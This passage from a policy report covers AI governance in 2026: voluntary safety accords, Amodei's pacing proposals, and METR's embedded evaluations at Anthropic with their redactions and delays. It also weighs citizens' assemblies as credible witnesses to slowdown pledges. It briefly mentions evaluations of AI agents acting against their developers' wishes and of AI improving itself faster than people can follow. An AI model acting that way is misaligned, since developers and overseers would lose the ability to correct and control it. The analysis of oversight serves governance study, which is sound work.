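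Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the same month. He later summarised its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

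The government preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

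Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing" (Newsweek, quoted in *Media Monitor*, 2026). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the message to be that companies should press ahead and police themselves. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

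Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose auditors before the standards are due, without knowing exactly what the auditors will have to audit.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, in the sequel to his September essay, Amodei proposed making some of these arrangements law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training runs. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

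The proposals need a willing Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders want legislation, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

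The table separates what people called for from what they had promised by a certain date and what they had done by 5 December.

| Subject | Calls for action | Promises with dates | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Amodei wants evaluators inside every leading company | Six companies to hire auditors by 31 December | METR evaluators at work in Anthropic; OpenAI's agreements with four assessors |
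| Internal checks | Trump praises self-policing | Safety teams by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | – |
| Slower development | Employees want tools for slowing down; Amodei wants legal speed limits | – | Anthropic's first voluntary steps towards Amodei's framework |

All the accord's promises with set dates concern monitoring AI development, so a company could keep them all without slowing down. Monitoring is still useful, because companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to confirm that the others were doing so.

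### The terms on which evaluators report

METR, a nonprofit, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

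| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

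METR's first results under the new arrangement appeared on 5 November. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

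Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Redactions probably mattered more in the autumn because METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the evidence for a conclusion about safety was also a commercial secret.

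Outside access revealed information that readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

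### Can a rival or a government rely on the reports?

In the stag hunt described earlier, a company holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 60% sure that the rival is keeping a promise to slow down, and that an evaluator inside the rival would notice a broken promise 80% of the time. If the evaluator can publish whatever it finds, a clean report raises the company's confidence to 88%. If the rival can hide half of the bad findings without a trace, a clean report raises it only to 71%. If the rival can hide three-quarters of them, the company's confidence rises only to 65%, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so it races.

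METR's right to disclose important redactions at Anthropic is valuable because it stops bad findings from disappearing unnoticed. But readers who cannot see the evidence still have to trust METR's judgment. An American competitor might, but the Chinese government has less reason to trust an American nonprofit working inside an American company, so these reports could do little by themselves to support an agreement between the United States and China.

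A request for delay can also make a report less useful. METR published its review of the July models 113 days after 15 July, partly because it was reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. That is longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests waiting before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. If evaluators took that long under his scheme, they would report their findings after the wait had ended.

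Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and METR is too close to the people it checks. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. This comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. In an earlier clarification of its role, METR had said that it did not claim to have audited companies or to provide meaningful oversight.

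Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a different conflict of interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but it has a valuable business relationship with Anthropic to protect. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better and points out that neither exists yet.

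Testing whether AI models are safe is also technically difficult. Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science of these tests as well as the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only one team can see a model's training, other teams can't repeat its work and catch its mistakes.

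### The charge of capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few firms within it, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Costly rules can favor large firms even if they apply equally to everyone. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation. That amount is 0.4% of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but 40% for one with $500 million. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would change less for Anthropic than for a rival without them.

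The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait before using a much stronger model would hurt the leading company most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Congress could also exempt small developers from the evaluation requirements. Amodei answers such suspicions by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, so the better test is whether experts with no stake in Anthropic would support each rule on its merits. Sacks also has an interest, since he speaks for an administration that prefers self-policing.

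### Leaving the companies or suing them

On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

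In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described this choice as one between exit and voice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from inside, but if those who care most leave first, the people who remain may complain less. The more than a thousand people who signed the letter, a cautious request, chose voice and kept their jobs. Coxon chose exit, and his post drew over 115 million views by the next day.

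Amodei thinks good employers can use recruitment to put pressure on the whole industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, safety-minded staff who leave the industry give up some influence. But Amodei wants to recruit these staff, and he gives no figures.

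On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. In his essay later that month, Amodei called halting development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

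The lawsuit may affect what executives are willing to say, whoever wins. A warning that a court can use against the speaker is more believable because making it carries a legal risk. That risk also gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further warnings. Governments and the public would then hear less from the people who know most about the danger.

### What a few months can show

Coxon's resignation cannot have started the companies' talk of pacing, because Anthropic had already proposed a pause mechanism in June and employees had published their letter in July. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others before him had given the same warning in one form or another. The July break-ins may have made people more willing to listen, much as the hot summer of 1988 did for James Hansen's testimony on climate change.

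It is hard to say what produced the accord, because the employees' letter, the break-ins, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay all came in the preceding ten weeks, and midterm elections were five weeks away. Any of these could have prompted the White House to act. The employees had asked for tools to slow development, but the accord's promises with set dates provide auditors and safety teams instead.

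Anthropic's work with METR is easier to trace. In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, and METR had started by mid-October. But METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the promise extended an existing relationship. OpenAI's agreements came two months after Amodei's call and six weeks after the accord. That timing fits equally well with his theory that companies copy each other's good practices and with OpenAI preparing for the auditors that the accord required.

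After 31 December anyone will be able to ask whether the six companies have hired their auditors, but the effect on safety will take longer to judge. Factories in Bangladesh needed about five years to make most of their repairs, and King and Lenox used ten years of pollution data to show that Responsible Care was not working. The most informative event would be an unwelcome finding that led a company to hold back a model it wanted to use. METR's doubts about the July threshold were unwelcome, but METR published them too late to affect how Anthropic handled the models concerned that month.

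## Citizens' deliberation on catastrophic risks: trials and proposals

Ordinary citizens took almost no part in the talks between AI companies, evaluators and governments in 2026, except by answering pollsters. Polls are a poor substitute for taking part. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Respondents usually answer within seconds and without hearing the other side.

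Some governments and researchers have therefore turned to minipublics, which bring small groups of citizens together to hear evidence and deliberate.

### How a minipublic works

The citizens' assembly is the best-known type of citizens' deliberation. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to city planning. The host of Denizen's podcast *Citizens Assemblies* compares serving on an assembly to jury duty, except that members recommend policies.

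A government or other sponsor sets a question and, ideally, promises to respond to the recommendations. Organisers then choose the assembly's members by lot (sortition). Most people decline, so there are usually two lotteries. Suppose organisers write to 20,000 random addresses and 800 people volunteer, of whom 60% have degrees, compared with 30% of all adults. For an assembly of 100, a computer would draw 30 members from the 480 graduates and 70 from the 320 others, and would balance age, sex and region similarly. The assembly would mirror the country on those traits, but it might still have too many members who trust institutions or enjoy meetings.

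Next, members learn about the subject from briefing papers and speakers. An advisory group that includes people from opposing sides checks the papers and helps choose the speakers. Members question the speakers, then talk at small tables, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a turn. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish a report. Finally, the sponsor responds, preferably by saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the rest.

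Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argues on a podcast that selection by lot changes people's incentives because members cannot be re-elected, so they have no campaign to fund and less reason to think only about the next few years.

A deliberative poll measures how discussion changes opinion. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants answer in private and do not have to agree, so officials receive percentages rather than the recommendations and reasons that a citizens' assembly gives them. In the better designs, researchers also survey a control group that does not deliberate, so that they can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news.

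Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% before deliberation to 84% after. In 1999 the state required suppliers to add renewable power, and it later became the country's largest producer of wind energy. The polls probably helped, because the companies had to consult customers about their plans and regulators attended the meetings, although Texas also has a lot of wind.

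### Asteroids, geoengineering and climate change

In November 2014 NASA supported two one-day forums, in Phoenix and Boston, where nearly 200 people discussed how to detect dangerous asteroids and who should respond to a threat. They also compared two versions of a planned mission, one to capture a small asteroid whole and the other to collect a boulder from a larger one. Most preferred the boulder version, and NASA chose it in March 2015. NASA also had engineering reasons for that choice, so the forums' influence is hard to judge. The government cancelled the mission two years later.

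Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. In 2010 Britain's Natural Environment Research Council held a public dialogue on it, *Experiment Earth?*, with about 85 people from Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall. They generally preferred removing carbon dioxide from the air to reflecting sunlight, and did not want either method to replace emissions cuts.

The psychologist Nick Pidgeon and colleagues held workshops with 32 people about a planned geoengineering experiment. Researchers intended to pump water to a balloon a kilometre high, to test equipment that might one day release sunlight-reflecting particles. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. A poll that asked only whether people supported geoengineering would have missed this distinction. The project's researchers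 cancelled the test in 2012 because of a dispute over a patent application and a lack of rules for such experiments, so the workshops did not decide the outcome.

The Global Assembly of 2021 was the first attempt to represent the whole world with people chosen by lottery. Organisers drew 100 locations at random, giving densely populated places a higher chance of selection. Local organisations recruited candidates near each one, and a second lottery chose 100 members to match the world's population by age, sex, education and views on climate change. They deliberated online for 68 hours, with interpreters, between October and December.

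Members of the Global Assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow in November and continued to meet for weeks after the summit ended. No government had promised to respond, and the declaration had no visible effect on the negotiations. However, the organisers showed that people with no common language, some of whom had never used a computer, could produce a joint text.

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, backed by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that it brought together another 100 people for more than 40 hours before the 2025 climate summit in Brazil. The organisers worked with the host government, which gave this assembly a closer link to power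 than the 2021 one had. Global assemblies remain rare. *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026), a guide based on a European assembly, notes that most assemblies stay within national or local borders.

### Two processes that governments largely set aside

In the summer of 2003 the British government spent about £500,000 on *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Anyone could attend one of the more than 600 meetings, and almost 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

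The open invitation made the result easy to dismiss, because people with strong views were more likely to come. Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed a representative sample soon afterwards and found that only a little over a third opposed GM food, while many were undecided. The organisers had partly anticipated this problem by recruiting 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue to meet twice in small groups. They began with milder opinions, but many became more doubtful as they learned more. The open meetings therefore exaggerated the opposition, but activists were not the only people with doubts.

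The debate was also badly timed, because it ended in July, before the results of the government's field trials of GM crops came out in October. In March 2004 ministers approved one type of GM maize in principle, based on those trials. The manufacturer withdrew it weeks later, complaining about the conditions. Opponents of GM crops got the result they wanted, but probably not because of the debate.

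France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was much better designed and came with a more explicit promise. In 2019 organisers chose 150 people by lot and asked them how to cut French emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations. The budget was about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

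After nine months, the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. In early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Even so, France adopted a climate law that year based partly on their work. A promise to act on recommendations was more useful than no promise, but the members could not enforce it.

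### Deliberation about AI

The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) describes a collection of case studies covering more than 80 public participation exercises on AI from the previous five years. More than 200,000 people from over 95 countries took part. That is an average of about 2,500 per exercise, so most participants probably answered questions online rather than deliberating for days.

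Taiwan held one of the few citizens' deliberations with a clear link to law. In 2024 the government wanted to respond to online scam advertisements that used AI-generated images of famous people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose a statistically representative group of 447 people (Tang).

The participants met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system displayed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each group could put forward only ideas that all its members could live with, so no group put forward the most drastic proposals (Tang). That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The assembly may have made the law easier to pass, although ministers already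 wanted to act and a law against fraud was unlikely to be unpopular.

Companies have run larger exercises. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) describes a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which Meta ran with Stanford researchers and nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025 Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with several companies and about 500 people in the United States and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than handling matters such as health or money.

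In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, about 1,000 Americans suggested and voted on principles for an AI model, and the researchers then trained a model on the results. According to Landemore, this model was less biased in some areas than the version trained on Anthropic's own principles. But Anthropic wrote its January 2026 principles for Claude with a small internal team and some outside experts.

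The British government listened more closely in 2025, when it asked schools to discuss AI in the classroom. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, and many stressed that their relationships with teachers mattered. Davies, whose organisation Connected by Data ran the project, writes that it led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools.

Apart from Anthropic's broader exercise, these trials covered practical uses of AI. None asked participants what chance of human extinction they would accept, so the trials are evidence that people can discuss a technical subject, but not of what people would decide about the largest risks.

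### Changed opinions and changed policies

Researchers can measure changes in opinion quite well, especially in deliberative polls with control groups, but influence on policy is much harder to measure. In 2020 the OECD published follow-up data on 55 deliberative processes. In about three-quarters of these processes, authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations.

That figure may overstate the influence of minipublics, because the OECD had implementation data for only a minority of the nearly 300 processes it had identified, and successful organisers may have been more willing to report what happened. Governments also choose which questions to ask, and they may hold an assembly when they already want to act. A good test would randomly assign 20 of 40 towns facing a similar decision to hold an assembly, then compare what the two groups did. Researchers have seldom done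 anything like this, and they cannot do it with a global assembly because there would be no comparison group.

The Texas polls, the schools dialogue and the Taiwanese assembly all had sponsors who could act on the results, but the Global Assembly of 2021 did not. This is consistent with the view that a link to decision-makers matters more than the quality of the discussion, although the three successful cases also dealt with easier subjects.

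### An assembly as a witness

In September 2026 Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of advanced AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes two linked races, one between companies and one between the US and Chinese governments. Each government fears that slowing down would give the other an advantage, and American companies cite the race with China to argue against binding rules at home.

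Landemore and Tang regard both races as stag hunts, so they see no need for a world authority with the power to punish. Each rival would need assurance that the others were also holding back, which would require verification and a witness they all found credible. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the two doubt the evaluators could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

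A variation on the stag hunt with evaluators shows how a trusted citizens' assembly could make an evaluator's report more credible. In the example, China holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that an American company is keeping a promise to slow down. China starts out 60% sure. An honest evaluator would notice a broken promise 80% of the time, but China thinks there is a 75% chance that the company controls the evaluator, in which case the report would be clean whatever the company did. A clean report therefore raises China's confidence only to 65%, so it races. If a trusted assembly lowered China's estimate of that chance from 75% to 25%, the same report would raise its confidence to 79%, and China would hold back.

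The assembly would have to earn this trust. It might choose the evaluators itself, question them, or compare reports from several teams. If it only repeated a report from a company's evaluator, China would have no reason to be less suspicious. The argument also fails if either side thinks it can win safely and so sees a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2023 Landemore wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Tang and Andrew Sorota. According to Democracy Without Borders, she and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested putting a worldwide citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board, either in place of the appointed members or alongside them. The assembly would have had direct authority, but only over one company.

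Landemore's August plan has three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. A draft "constitution" for AI could be ready within months. People would then discuss and revise it online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly convened by the UN. The constitution would have no legal force, but Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the Declaration, and states that violate it lose some reputation.

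### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track campaign wants many local discussions to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and colleagues, calls for official meetings to include "docking points", at which leaders must hear and consider citizens' conclusions. The campaign does not want the UN to run every discussion. In his submission to the UN, Davies wrote that the dialogue could encourage communities to organise their own simply by showing that their views would be heard.

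Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, describes three formats.

| | Time | Participants | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever comes | Open invitation | Informal questions and views |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours | 15 to 50 | Invitations aimed at diversity | Individual and shared views |
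| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours | 30 to 100 | By lot, to match the population | Report with recommendations |

The campaign aims for hundreds of community assemblies before the next UN dialogue. According to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), it had no dedicated budget at the end of July. The University of Sheffield, Switzerland's foreign ministry and two other bodies had provided the initial funding. Connected by Data is the interim secretariat and has been planning a permanent delivery unit.

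The table compares this campaign with Landemore's two plans.

| | Global witness (September) | Three-stage constitution (August) | Citizens' Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | An assembly that reflects humanity's diversity | Chatbot users first, then wider deliberation and assemblies | Mostly by invitation, with some assemblies chosen by lot |
| Mandate | Give rivals credible assurance that others are slowing down | Say what AI should do and never do | Bring public views into global and local decisions |
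| Funding | Independent of AI companies and governments | AI companies at first, with public money for assemblies | Seed grants so far; seeking more |
| Link to power | Changes what rivals expect of each other | Reputation, and exclusion from cooperation for those who refuse | Docking points at the UN |

Independence from companies and governments makes a witness more credible but excludes the richest sponsors. The August plan would have rich sponsors but less credibility, because the companies would pay for and run a consultation on what they should be allowed to do. Landemore proposes that the UN take responsibility for the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

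A cheaper option is to use existing institutions. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a plan for an expert body with money to commission deliberation from others. The body could, for instance, pay a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment.

### Speed and framing

A full citizens' assembly takes months. The French convention took nine, and the Global Assembly's members met for about ten weeks after a long period of recruitment. Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for AI developers, so an assembly that started recruiting when the wait began would probably finish too late.

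Landemore proposes beginning with the fast consultation and letting slower assemblies correct it if there is time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries working in parallel, each on one part of the problem and able to reconvene quickly. A permanent assembly would also save time because it would already have members and staff. In *From Projects to Permanence*, MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues (2026) propose such assemblies for cities and regions.

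It may be best to ask assemblies only questions that can be settled in advance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical fault. An assembly could decide this year what chance of catastrophe is too high to allow a training run, and evaluators could then apply that limit to each case. Adrian Kent wanted something similar for collider experiments. But acting as a witness is a different job, because it requires members to judge what companies are doing now.

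How organisers present a question can also affect the answer. Davies found this in 2026 when he tried out an hour-long conversation with 31 people at a Women's Institute meeting in the English village of Randwick. For each possible future, he tended to describe the fear first and then the hope, because he did not want people to leave frightened and powerless. One participant later told him this had made AI seem too positive. Others felt he was pushing them to engage with AI when they might have preferred to reject it. Only 15 of the 31 handed in a message for decision-makers.

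Davies tried to be balanced and published his mistakes so that others could avoid them. A sponsor with a financial interest might be less careful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about sortition and deliberation have inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy. A company can run a fair discussion about how politely a chatbot should answer while keeping the question of whether to build its successor off the agenda.

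AI facilitators and summarisers are another source of bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualistic than any society surveyed. She suggests using several models, so that people could check a record of their disagreements, and having human participants correct the result. Using several models would do little against a bias they all share.

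### Language and exclusion

A global assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Roughly five would speak English as their first language, so most would depend on interpreters and translated evidence. Many languages have no settled equivalent for technical terms such as "alignment". The margin of error for a random sample of 100 is about ten percentage points, so a 55% majority in the assembly could be a minority in the world as a whole.

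Tang accepts that most people will never be invited, and says they need other places to take part and to pass on what they know to those who are. The Citizens' Track could provide such places. Davies also warns against relying on digital consultation, and recommends working with local organisations that can reach people who are offline but whose jobs, schools or hospitals use AI.

The first stage of Landemore's August plan would have a much larger gap, because it relies on services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, none of which officially operates in mainland China. A consultation through them would miss most people in one of the two countries that matter most. Landemore concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative and that this would limit the document's legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected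 the exclusion. In many countries that correction took more than a century, so it is a poor precedent for an emergency measure.

### Secrets and people not yet born

An assembly that judges whether AI companies are slowing down may need dangerous or commercially sensitive evidence, like what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Companies would hesitate to show such evidence to a hundred randomly chosen people from dozens of countries, and foreign intelligence services would have reason to approach the members.

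Landemore and Tang separate verification from witnessing, which partly addresses the problem of secrecy. Evaluators could see the companies' secrets, while citizens questioned the evaluators about their methods, their independence and their reasons for each redaction. Citizens could reasonably conclude that an evaluator was evasive without seeing any code. But if they could not see the crucial evidence, they would be vouching for the evaluators' character more than for the companies' conduct.

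Future people cannot take part in an assembly, but Chwalisz's argument about elections gives some reason to expect citizens chosen by lot to think further ahead than politicians do. Organisers can also ask some participants to speak for later generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba divided residents into groups to discuss its long-term plans and asked some groups to imagine that they were living in 2060. Those groups chose more ambitious projects, with benefits further in the future, than the others did. This shows that instructions can change what people recommend, but not that people in 2060 would agree with the recommendations. The exercise also did not deal with extinction, where the question is whether later generations will exist at all.

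### Would Washington or Beijing listen?

The United States currently has little interest in a global forum. It voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range does not show a trend.

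These polls suggest that a national assembly might have more influence in Washington than a global one with four Americans in it. Members of Congress could cite the considered views of their own voters, which the White House would find harder to dismiss as foreign interference. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) makes a related argument for working below the global level. In its summary of the paper, DemocracyNext says a global assembly sounds attractive but "there is no public authority with teeth" at that level. It prefers local and regional assemblies, and assemblies on EU policy, where a public body can act on the results.

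This objection is serious for the Citizens' Track and for Landemore's August plan, because both need someone to carry out what citizens recommend. It is less serious for the idea of a witness, which would work by changing what rivals believe. But local assemblies cannot do that either, because an assembly in the United States or China would not reassure the other country's government.

Landemore argues that countries refusing to take part in the August plan could lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research, computing power or chips. This threat might work on smaller countries, but it is hard to see who would carry it out against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

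The UN could hear from citizens sooner, at its second Global Dialogue on AI, though the dialogue could not make rules. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), new co-chairs are preparing the dialogue, so the campaign still has a chance to get docking points onto the agenda.

China's government has sometimes acted on the results of deliberation, but on a much smaller scale. In 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, held a deliberative poll to choose among 30 building projects. About 235 residents chosen by lot took part, and afterwards they gave much higher priority to sewage treatment. The local government funded their top 12 projects. The officials had chosen the question, kept control of the budget and faced no foreign rival. An independent assembly on the pace of AI would require Beijing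 to let foreigners and randomly chosen Chinese citizens judge a strategic programme in public.
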